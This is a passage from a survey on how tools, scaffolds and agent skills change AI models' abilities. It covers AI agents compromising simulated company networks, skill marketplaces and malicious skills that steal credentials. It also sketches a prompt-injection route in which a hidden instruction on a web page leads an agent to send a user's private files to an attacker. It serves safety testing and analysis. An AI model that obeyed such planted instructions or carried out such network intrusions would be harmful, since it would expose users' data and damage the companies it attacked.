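The page compares three attempts on the Equifax network. With only the command line, Sonnet 3.5 searched the computer it had started on, wrongly concluded that its environment was too restricted, and stopped without finding the target network. With Incalmo, the same model copied the data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 needed only the command line, because it recognised a well-known flaw and could write working code to exploit it from memory.

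According to Anthropic, Sonnet 3.5 could already plan an attack when something else handled the details, but it lacked technical knowledge and couldn't recover when an approach failed. This fits the experiments in which Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo, because some models succeeded with the high-level tasks even when they couldn't ask for a list of routes. But Incalmo still worked out some of the details behind each task, so the models didn't do all the planning themselves.

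### When a newer model can replace a toolkit

The Equifax result suggests that a later model may do without a custom toolkit what an earlier one could do only with one. The comparison is a good one because both models worked from a command line with the same kind of standard software. Sonnet 4.5 no longer needed the custom toolkit on this network, but it still needed a way to run commands, and it had the many tools that come with Kali Linux.

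The network was also an unusually favourable case. The flaw dated from 2017, was well documented and was central to one of the most famous data breaches, so a newer model may simply have had more information about it. The study had also been public for some time, and a later revision of the paper warns that developers might include the test networks in their training data. Anthropic's results don't suggest that this happened, but success on a replica of a famous attack is weaker evidence about networks that are absent from a model's training data. The lack of progress on five of the nine networks also suggests that the success may not carry over to other networks.

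Whether a newer model can do without a tool also depends on what the tool supplies. Incalmo provided correct commands and knowledge of publicly known flaws, which a model can learn in training, but training can't give it a password that only a company's employees know, access to a machine it can't otherwise reach, or the laboratory equipment that ChemCrow controlled. Researchers disagree about whether the advantage from tools is shrinking in general, but it should shrink fastest for tools that mostly supply public knowledge and reliable technique.

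Testing with a custom toolkit can therefore give early warning. Sonnet 3.5's results with Incalmo showed something that a later model would do on the Equifax network with standard software. They did not show when this would happen or on which other networks. A developer that tested only with a command line would have recorded a score of zero on the Equifax network and had no warning of the later result.

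### Harder networks in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since reported that models succeeded on more difficult networks. It began measuring models' security skills in 2023 through conversations with them, then moved to separate hacking challenges and later to simulated attacks with many steps.

One of these simulations, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network with no active defenders. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Results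 kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit might have improved them further.

Mythos Preview initially failed on another simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. By May it had completed that one too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results on a much better defended network. These are the shares of attempts that fully succeeded:

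| Simulated network | Reported | Model | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
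| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the difference on Zero Energy could not. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that an infrastructure problem cut short.

Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Its builders did not plant a route for the models to find. The models started from a Kali Linux machine with no login details and no internet access, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models "built or repaired their own tools". They also ran experiments to test their ideas about the network's defences.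 AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

A model that writes its own tools complicates the comparison between testing with tools and testing without them. Sonnet 3.5 needed researchers to build Incalmo before it could attack a whole network. Given a command line and enough time, the Astra models could produce some of what they needed during the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If each run had been stopped after 75 minutes, the limit for Incalmo, very few would probably have succeeded.

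The network was easier to attack than AISI intended, because a setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems from the start. Their perfect record may therefore overstate what they could do against the network as AISI designed it. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and no security team was watching for intruders. Zero Energy lacked the cloud services that real companies usually rely on. The versions AISI tested also lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public models.

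Despite these advantages, AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. AISI thought a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve performance. That is a reasonable claim about the models' skills, but a company can't infer from it how its own defended network would fare.

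Irregular, another evaluator, also measured a sharp increase in ability with GPT-6 Astra, although the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller on individual tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on the individual tasks that simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's score left little room for improvement, so those tasks could not have revealed a gap like the one on Zero Energy. On evading detection, where both models had plenty of room to improve, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The absence of a security team may therefore have mattered a great deal on Zero Energy.

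GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy also occurred with one particular set of tools. Sonnet 3.5 did equally poorly on the Equifax network until researchers gave it Incalmo, and AISI's test can't show whether a custom toolkit would have helped GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way.

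## November 2024 to 2026: from a vetted list of plug-ins to open marketplaces

Building Incalmo took a research team, but most people who extend an agent today install something a stranger has published. ChatGPT's plug-in store held a little more than 1,000 plug-ins when OpenAI closed it in 2024. By September 2026, one marketplace listed more than 1.5 million agent skills. In controlled tests, a typical public skill makes little difference, but one that suits the task can let an agent regularly complete work that it otherwise always fails.

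### The end of ChatGPT plug-ins

OpenAI chose which plug-ins appeared in ChatGPT's store, and abandoned plug-ins within a year. On 6 November 2023, it removed them from ChatGPT's home screen, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI pissed off developers by phasing out plugins*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in an interview that plug-ins lacked "product market fit", or roughly, that too few people wanted them. From 19 March 2024, users could no longer start conversations with plug-ins, and existing conversations ended on 9 April, as the forum thread *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins* records.

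OpenAI pointed developers towards GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build and share. Its reasons were commercial, and companies still wanted to connect their services to language models. Zapier now sends former users of its ChatGPT plug-in to a service that is based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and offers more than 9,000 applications and 40,000 actions.

### A shared standard for tools

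Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says developers had to write a separate connection for every new data source. Connecting ten applications to 100 services this way takes 1,000 connections. With a shared standard, each application and each service adds support once, for a total of 110 implementations.

Rival companies soon adopted the standard. OpenAI decided to do so in March 2025 and Google in April, according to news reports cited in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to a new fund at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers. Claude's directory offered just over 75 connections at the time, so nearly all of these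 servers were outside it.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers one or more tools. The client is the part of the scaffold that communicates with the server. Under the MCP specification, the client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each one, including its name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The scaffold then gives these definitions to the model and handles the model's calls in the usual way, except that the server runs the tool.

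A model can therefore use a tool that the model's developer has never heard of. A server may add or remove tools after a user has connected, and it may offer different tools to users with different permissions. Servers that support change notices should send one to every subscribed client.

The specification leaves many safety decisions to application developers. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't prescribe how the application should ask. It does require clients to distrust a server's labels for how its tools behave, unless they trust the server. Anyone can publish a server without approval from the company whose model will use it.

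### How a skill reaches the model

Anthropic introduced agent skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. A skill is a folder that contains a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and often other material. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how an agent loads it in stages:

1. When a session starts, the scaffold puts the name and short description of every installed skill into the model's prompt.
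2. If the model judges that a skill suits the task, it reads the rest of SKILL.md into its context.
3. The instructions may mention other files in the folder, which the model opens only if it needs them.
4. The folder may also contain scripts, which the model can run without reading them.

Anthropic's example is a skill for working with PDF documents. According to Anthropic, Claude already understood PDFs well but had limited ability to edit them. The skill's instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, so the model doesn't have to read them when it only needs to extract text. The skill also includes a short Python program that lists the fields in a form.

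Loading in stages saves space in the model's context and lets a skill hold far more material than the model could read at once. This makes a thorough review harder, because the reviewer has to check files that an agent may open only rarely.

Skills also work with rival products. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that all load skills in broadly this way. They differ in which folders they search and how many descriptions they show the model, so the same model may find a skill in one scaffold and miss it in another.

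### What a log can show

A tool call leaves a clear record. The tool's name, its inputs and its result all pass through the scaffold, and the MCP specification advises clients to log them. If an agent deletes a customer's details, an investigator can find the call that did it.

The log of an agent using a skill shows when the agent opened the skill's instructions and what it did afterwards. But the model read those instructions together with the user's request, earlier results and perhaps other skills, and any of these could have influenced its next action. *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, Help Net Security's summary of a report by Noma Security, describes linking an action to one instruction in a skill as guesswork.

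That is often true, but some effects are easy to recognise. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, examined records of agents writing software and found that some agents had followed a skill's template even where it contradicted the task, for example by putting the required files in the wrong place. An instruction that makes a model slightly more willing to take risks probably doesn't leave traces like these in the finished work.

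Testers can also measure a skill's effect by running the same task with and without it. One comparison is rarely enough, because agents' results vary a lot between runs. Han and colleagues made 3,920 such comparisons. In 240 of them, the share of checks passed differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two runs, and the run with the skill did better about as often as it did worse.

### How many tools there are, and what they do

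*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the largest study of published MCP tools. Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. After removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred and entries that weren't servers, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools in February 2026. That was 36 times the number of tools in January 2025, about 4,900.

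Tools for software and other computing work made up 67% of the total, and servers devoted mainly to such work received 90% of downloads. Business, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads.

Stein also sorted the tools into those that only fetch information, those that help with analysis, and those that act on the outside world, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because people downloaded servers that let agents control a browser or a whole computer. These servers are hard to classify by risk because an agent can use a browser for almost anything. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026.

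Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and a download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool. Stein also counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Developers download packages more than other people do, which probably exaggerates the share of software tools. The figures also leave out private tools inside companies.

A public listing may also be less useful than it looks. In August 2025, *LiveMCPBench* (2025) collected 5,588 server listings from one marketplace, but kept only 70 servers after excluding those that needed access keys and checking that the rest worked. People can get keys, so the servers that need them still count as feasible support.

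AI systems now help write many of the tools. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The supply of tools therefore depends less now on how many people can program.

Skills have multiplied even faster. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 31,132 different skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. *Agent Skills* (2026) found 40,285 on another marketplace, skills.sh, on 5 February 2026. By September, skills.sh reported more than 1.55 million, a figure that Han and colleagues cite. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest total, 2,014,000 skills across GitHub, marketplaces and partner companies in spring 2026.

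The number of distinct, working skills is much smaller. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, and could download only 767,430 of the skills. *SkillsVote* (2026) gathered more than 1.68 million skills, including over 5,000 named "skill-creator" and over 3,000 named "frontend-design".

Software is also prominent among skills, but less so than among MCP tools. In Li and colleagues' data, command-line and build tools made up 22.4% of category labels, business 17.0% and general software development 14.3%. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) looked only at skills for software work and found that "development" was the largest category on the marketplaces it examined. Readers can infer little from such labels about how dangerous the skills are. Research skills, which might include laboratory methods, make up the last 6.9% of Li and colleagues' labels together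 with lifestyle, databases and blockchain.

### Large gains from well-chosen skills

SkillsBench is the main evidence that skills can greatly improve an agent. Li and colleagues assembled 87 tasks in eight fields, each with one or more skills and an automatic test of the result. They tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold, running each task three times with the skills and three times without. The skills were allowed to include instructions for solving a type of problem, but not the answer to the task.

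On average, skills raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The benefit depended partly on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold.

Li and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement each combination achieved:

g = (score with skills − score without) / (1 − score without)

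GPT-5.5 in OpenHands rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, which is 0.158 / 0.485, or about 33%, of its possible improvement. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model in the test, rose from 16.0% to 20.1%, only 5% of its possible improvement. Small models in earlier tests similarly couldn't make much use of a calculator or debugger.

These are the average success rates in each field:

| Field | Tasks | Without skills | With skills |
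|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% |

Science and security, the fields that most worry safety testers, were among those with the largest gains. Li and colleagues think skills help more with specialised procedures that are rare in training data, which would also explain the smaller gains in software engineering and mathematics.

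Success rates on some tasks changed much more than the averages. On a task about detecting network intrusions, all 18 combinations scored zero when tested without the skills, but the agents succeeded 81.5% of the time with them.

Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with skills. Li and colleagues found that some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method, replaced a better approach the model would otherwise have taken, or led it to use software it couldn't debug. But the largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of the 54 attempts at a task, so chance could explain some of these cases.

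More instruction didn't always produce larger gains. Scores rose by an average of 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills, but by 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Exhaustive documentation raised scores by only 0.7 points.

In the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested with skills the agents wrote for themselves, success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were wrong but stated with confidence. This result may not hold for newer models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra built and repaired their own tools in the AI Security Institute's network simulation.

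The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much skills help with tasks in general. Reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, so the test leaves out many cases where a skill is useless. Li and colleagues also note that the skills gave the model more text to read, which might account for part of the improvement.

### Smaller gains when the agent has to search

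Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that SkillsBench's skills fit its tasks too closely. One task is to identify days of flooding at American river stations. Its three skills together come close to a complete solution, because they explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds and supply code for counting the days.

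Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and made the test harder step by step. These are the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 of SkillsBench's tasks:

| Skills available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, with free choice | 51.2% |
| The task's own skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
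| Five found by searching a collection that includes the task's own | 40.1% |
| Five found by searching a collection without them | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

The gain shrank from 20 points to 3, partly because the agent overlooked useful skills. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all of the task's own skills in only 49% of attempts. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse in the hardest condition than with no skills at all. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models, but the differences of 2.0 and 0.8 points are too small to be sure of this.

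Models have more trouble choosing the right skill from a large library. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model picked the right skill 96–98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills, 78% of the time from 128, and 64% of the time from 256. Better search methods can reduce this problem.

Loading an entire skill library into an agent's context works worse than searching it for a few relevant skills. *EconSkills* (2026) tested an agent on 360 tasks that involved finding economic data on live websites. The agent succeeded on 28.1% of tasks without skills, 28.3% when the scaffold selected five skills from a library of 50, and 11.4% with all 50 in its context. The five selected skills helped on tasks similar to those the library covered but hurt on the rest, so the overall success rate barely changed.

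*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents sometimes chose the correct skill and still failed, because they used it superficially, ran out of time or lacked software the task required. Sometimes a related skill other than the one intended for the task also helped.

Agents can recover some of the lost benefit by rewriting the skills they find to suit the task. Liu and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work that has no skills of its own, and the model's success rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5%. Public skills, once adapted, can therefore improve an agent's performance even when nobody has written one for the task.

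### Most public skills made little difference

Han and colleagues individually tested 98 software engineering skills from a public marketplace, writing ten programming tasks for each. Four combinations of a model and a scaffold attempted every task once with the skill and once without. The researchers loaded the skill directly, so the agent didn't have to find it.

The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills raised the score significantly, two lowered it significantly and 92 had no significant effect. The most useful skill dealt with a software library for program settings and raised the score by 17.7 points. Without the skill, half of the agents' runs never used the library that the tasks expected. The most harmful skill lowered the score by 17.0 points.

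At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone could produce up to about five false positives among 98 skills, so finding six significant results is not impressive. The best skill probably had a real effect, since it helped in all four combinations and on nine of its ten tasks. But ten tasks per skill are too few to detect a small benefit, so a skill with no significant effect may still help. Results also depended on the set-up. When Han and colleagues ran the same model in two scaffolds, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one and hurt in the other.

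Han and colleagues' results are compatible with those from SkillsBench. SkillsBench kept only tasks on which skills made a measurable difference, and many were specialised tasks outside programming, where models may lack the necessary procedures. Han and colleagues selected public skills without first checking whether they worked, in a field where the models were already capable. Their scores also count the share of checks passed, while SkillsBench counts only complete successes. Results on SkillsBench can also be hard to compare with each other, because its developers have changed the tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the 87-task version it used shared only 79 tasks with an earlier 86-task version.

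Han and colleagues' average is most useful to someone deciding whether to install a random skill. A safety tester has more reason to look at the exceptions, because a person with a particular goal can try many skills and keep the one that works. Dong and colleagues call the results with hand-picked skills an upper bound, because a person has already done the difficult work of choosing them. That is right for an ordinary user with a fixed library, but for capability overhang the results are a lower bound, because somebody may later publish a better skill.

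Dong and colleagues designed a test that compares no skills, hand-picked skills and skills that the agent finds for itself, each with and without memory of earlier successes. Memory matters because an agent that remembers how it solved a problem may not need the skill. By November 2026, they had described four research tasks but had not yet reported results.

### How a reviewed plug-in can change before someone uses it

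Suppose a careful reviewer approves a plug-in. The plug-in that a user later runs may still behave differently.

Automatic updates are one cause. Help Net Security explains that many users set their agents to fetch the latest version of an MCP server each time the agent starts. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 515 working servers with 9,273 past versions, an average of 18 each. Most updates are surely harmless, but a review of one version doesn't cover the next. Users can choose to stay on a fixed version, but then they have to install security fixes themselves. This is less of a problem for skills, which are usually ordinary files that change only when the user updates them.

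However, a skill's effect can change even if its text doesn't, when that text includes instructions for the agent to read a web page or download a program. Whoever controls the page can rewrite it after the review. Anthropic advises users to look for such instructions before installing a skill from a source they don't fully trust.

Copied listings cause a different problem, because a user may install a copy instead of the plug-in that the reviewer approved. Most of the thousands of skills that share a name are not malicious, but a user can't identify a particular skill by its name alone. MCP servers don't need unique names either. Marketplaces also apply different rules to publishers, as *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes about the two it studied, so a listing on one may have been checked more than a listing on another.

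Finally, plug-ins that are safe separately can be dangerous together. One might read a user's private files, another might open web pages written by strangers, and a third might send messages. An agent with all three could read a hidden instruction on a web page and send the private files to whoever wrote it. Noma Security reports that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also have access to sensitive data and untrusted text. A reviewer who looks at one plug-in at a time can't know what else the user has installed, and there are too many combinations to test.

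### Malicious skills, and why they are a separate problem

Attackers exploited several of these weaknesses in 2026. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers copied existing skills under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had many installs, the attackers added instructions to steal passwords and other credentials.

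Zenity Labs, the security company that discovered the campaign, counted more than 1.7 million installations of one family of these skills. This isn't a count of victims, since one person can install a skill several times and some installations may predate the malicious change. Vercel, which owns skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity Labs had identified, but users still had to delete the copies on their machines.

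In another campaign, ClawHavoc, attackers placed more than 300 malicious skills on a single marketplace, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. The skills disguised an information-stealing program as a routine part of their installation. Automatic scanners can miss such skills. Security companies have a commercial interest in the threat, so their totals warrant some caution, but the marketplaces removed the skills, which suggests that the danger was real.

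These attacks harm the people who install the skills, whereas capability overhang concerns what a willing user can achieve with a skill that works as described. A skill that steals passwords mostly misuses abilities the agent already has, such as reading files and sending data. But an accurately described skill for a security task can make the agent much more capable without containing anything that a scanner for malicious code should detect.

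A marketplace could therefore remove every malicious skill and still offer many that change what a model can do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that an agent's ability depends on both the underlying model and the tools, permissions and memory that people attach later. An update to an MCP server can add a powerful new tool as easily as a malicious one, and the model's developer may not find out about either.

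## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether the overhang is shrinking

A marketplace of skills matters less for safety testing if a model can do most of the same work with only a command line. In 2025, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether this was becoming true. Some thought companies were missing much of their models' ability, while others thought newer training methods brought most of it out before release. The evidence since then mostly supports the second, more optimistic view for coding, but it is much weaker for tasks that depend on private information, expert procedures or very large computing budgets.

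### The case that a large overhang remains

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, nobody knew about most of the abilities people have since found in it. Finding them took better prompts, better scaffolds and years of study. Companies now replace their models within months, and researchers put far more effort into improving the newest model than into learning what an old one can do.

A model may therefore be well past a danger threshold by the time a test first shows that it has reached it. People who hold this view also expect tests to err mostly by underestimating models, because it is easy to treat unknown abilities as absent.

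Sceptics ask for an example of a useful task that current models fail but could do with better support. Those who believe there is an overhang reply that people understand how to use models much better than they did three years ago, and will probably understand them better in another three. Failing to think of an example today is therefore weak evidence that none exists. To rule out an overhang, a tester would have to be better at elicitation than everyone who will work on the model in the years after its release.

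This is a strong argument that some overhang always exists, but it doesn't show that the overhang is growing. Short release cycles leave less time to explore each model, but many techniques that people find with one model also work on the next, so testers start with more known techniques each time.

### The case that training now does most of the elicitation

The optimists base their argument on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that this mostly draws out abilities the model acquired in its original training on text. A few thousand reinforcement learning problems can raise a model's mathematics score more than millions of worked examples did under an older method, and so little practice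 could hardly teach mathematics from scratch.

If this is right, developers now do much of the work that users and outside testers once did. They can let a model practise using a command line on thousands of software tasks, which no outside team could match by rewriting prompts. METR's 2024 experiment also suggests this, since OpenAI's training improved GPT-4 far more than METR's extra tools did.

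The optimists also propose testing whether the best model of a year ago, given the best prompts and tools available, could match today's best model. They doubt it could. When they watch models struggle with difficult bugs in unfamiliar code, the models seem to them to lack intelligence, not tools. They add that an expert who has to write detailed instructions for each task is doing part of the work.

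Interconnects also presents the counterargument that post-training can teach new skills, and acknowledges that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new. If reinforcement learning succeeded mostly by drawing out existing abilities, that supports the pessimists, because earlier models then had a large overhang that no tests had revealed, and another new method could reveal more.

The optimists make several exceptions themselves:

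- **Messy tasks.** A program can check within seconds whether code passes its tests, but it can't easily score a month of running a shop. Models get less practice at such work, so they may be able to do it better than tests suggest. One proposed remedy is to assume that a model could do as well on messy tasks as it does on the ones it trained on, but someone still has to judge which tasks are comparable.
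- **Very large budgets.** Spending as much on running a model as a human worker would cost, or more, might give results that would otherwise arrive 6 to 12 months later.
- **Biology.** A determined effort might get much more help with biological weapons out of a model than ordinary testing suggests. This would make models with public parameters more dangerous than they look.

The exceptions narrow the disagreement considerably. Biological risk is one of the main reasons for testing models before release, so a claim that excludes biology offers limited reassurance even if it is right about coding.

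### Simple scaffolds have caught up on coding

Published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, fit the optimists' view. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 23.2% with one scaffold and 38.8% with another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line, and 77.6% with the much more elaborate OpenHands. Anthropic's own score for the model was 80.9%. The difference between scaffolds fell from about 16 points to between 1 and 4, although different teams produced the scores and their set-ups may have differed in other ways.

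METR found a similar pattern when it compared commercial coding agents with its own scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, each agent could handle. It compares Claude Code with a simple loop, and Codex with a scaffold that generated and rated several possible actions at each step. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to measure their uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

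The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage, because their developers designed them for use with a person who checks the work. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also tested whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran a larger comparison with three models on 642 software tasks. Again, mini-SWE-agent offered only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode added tools for reading, searching and editing files. These are the shares of tasks solved:

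| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Most of the rest was variation between runs. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored so close to perfect that no scaffold could have helped them much. Inkling had more room to improve, particularly on the 51 hardest tasks, where it solved 29 with mini-SWE-agent, 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode. Even on those tasks, it sometimes did worse with more tools.

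### Scaffolds that still make a large difference

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Moving from the most basic scaffold to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the scores of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 by 8.5 points each. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

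The comparison favours scaffolds somewhat, because the researchers chose models with very similar scores on a public leaderboard. Their basic scaffold was also weak, with wordy tool descriptions and no retries after errors. The fullest scaffold checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. All three models improved at each step from the basic scaffold to the fullest, so the benefit is probably real. It came mainly from managing the same work better, not from access to anything new.

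Zhang and colleagues accept that a similar experiment could refute their claim by showing that the model matters more than the scaffold on long tasks when the models are about equally capable. Dan and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test but doesn't settle the matter. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the two similar models, switching models changed the score by 0.6 to 1.9 points, and switching scaffolds changed it by 0.9 to 1.7.

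A poor scaffold can still hide much of what a recent model can do. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software tasks in a specialised scaffold and 34% in a general one. They also cite a company whose agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after it cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2. It seems fairly easy to make a recent coding model look worse than it is, but much harder to improve on a simple, well-designed scaffold. A tester who uses such a scaffold probably misses less of a model's capability than a tester did in 2023.

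Outside coding, the choice of scaffold often matters more. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing the results of scientific papers by running code, but only 0.15 on a set of website tasks. The website estimate is very uncertain, ranging from nearly zero to 0.58. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points.

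*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on customer service, in which the choice of scaffold changed GPT-4o's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is harder to interpret because there were only 15 tasks and a single run could vary by 0.133 by chance. The results outside coding fit the optimists' exception for messy tasks, but they don't show whether the effect of scaffolds on those tasks is growing or shrinking.

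### What happened when testers removed tools

Government bodies from Singapore, the UK, Japan and several other countries, together with the European Commission, tested the optimists' claim more directly in a joint exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gave two unnamed models hacking puzzles from Intercode and the harder Cybench. The scaffold normally offered tools for running Bash commands, running Python and editing text. The testers then removed either the Bash tools or the Python tool, while still telling the model in the prompt that it had them.

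Success rates fell only slightly overall, because the models found ways around the missing tool. They ran Python from the command line when they lacked the Python tool, and wrote Python programs to run Bash commands when they lacked the Bash tools. One model had more trouble adapting when it lost Bash, while the other did about equally well whichever tool was missing.

On Intercode, working around the loss of the Python tool increased token use about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. Success rates alone don't show this increase, and a token limit could have turned some of those successes into failures. Even when a model can succeed without the tool, having it still matters to someone with a small budget.

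The result also depends on the testers having left Bash and Python installed on the machine, so each model lost a convenient way to reach a program, not the program itself. Seah and colleagues recommend that future tests remove Python completely or stop Python programs from running Bash commands. Even with all their tools, the models solved only about a tenth or less of the Cybench tasks, so their scores there had little room to fall.

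The failures on Intercode suggest that other missing tools may have mattered more. When the testers scanned the records with a language model, it found problems caused by the lack of internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard tasks but in very few easy ones. Missing applications usually appeared alongside these problems. This shows why removing one of two overlapping tools is a mild test, but it doesn't prove that internet access would have led to success, since an agent that is already stuck may go online to look for help.

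### Was it Mythos Preview or its scaffold?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and gave only selected partners access to the model. Security researchers then argued about whether the model or the system around it, called the scaffold, explained the results. If the scaffold explained most of them, cheaper models that anyone could use might already have had much the same ability, undetected in tests.

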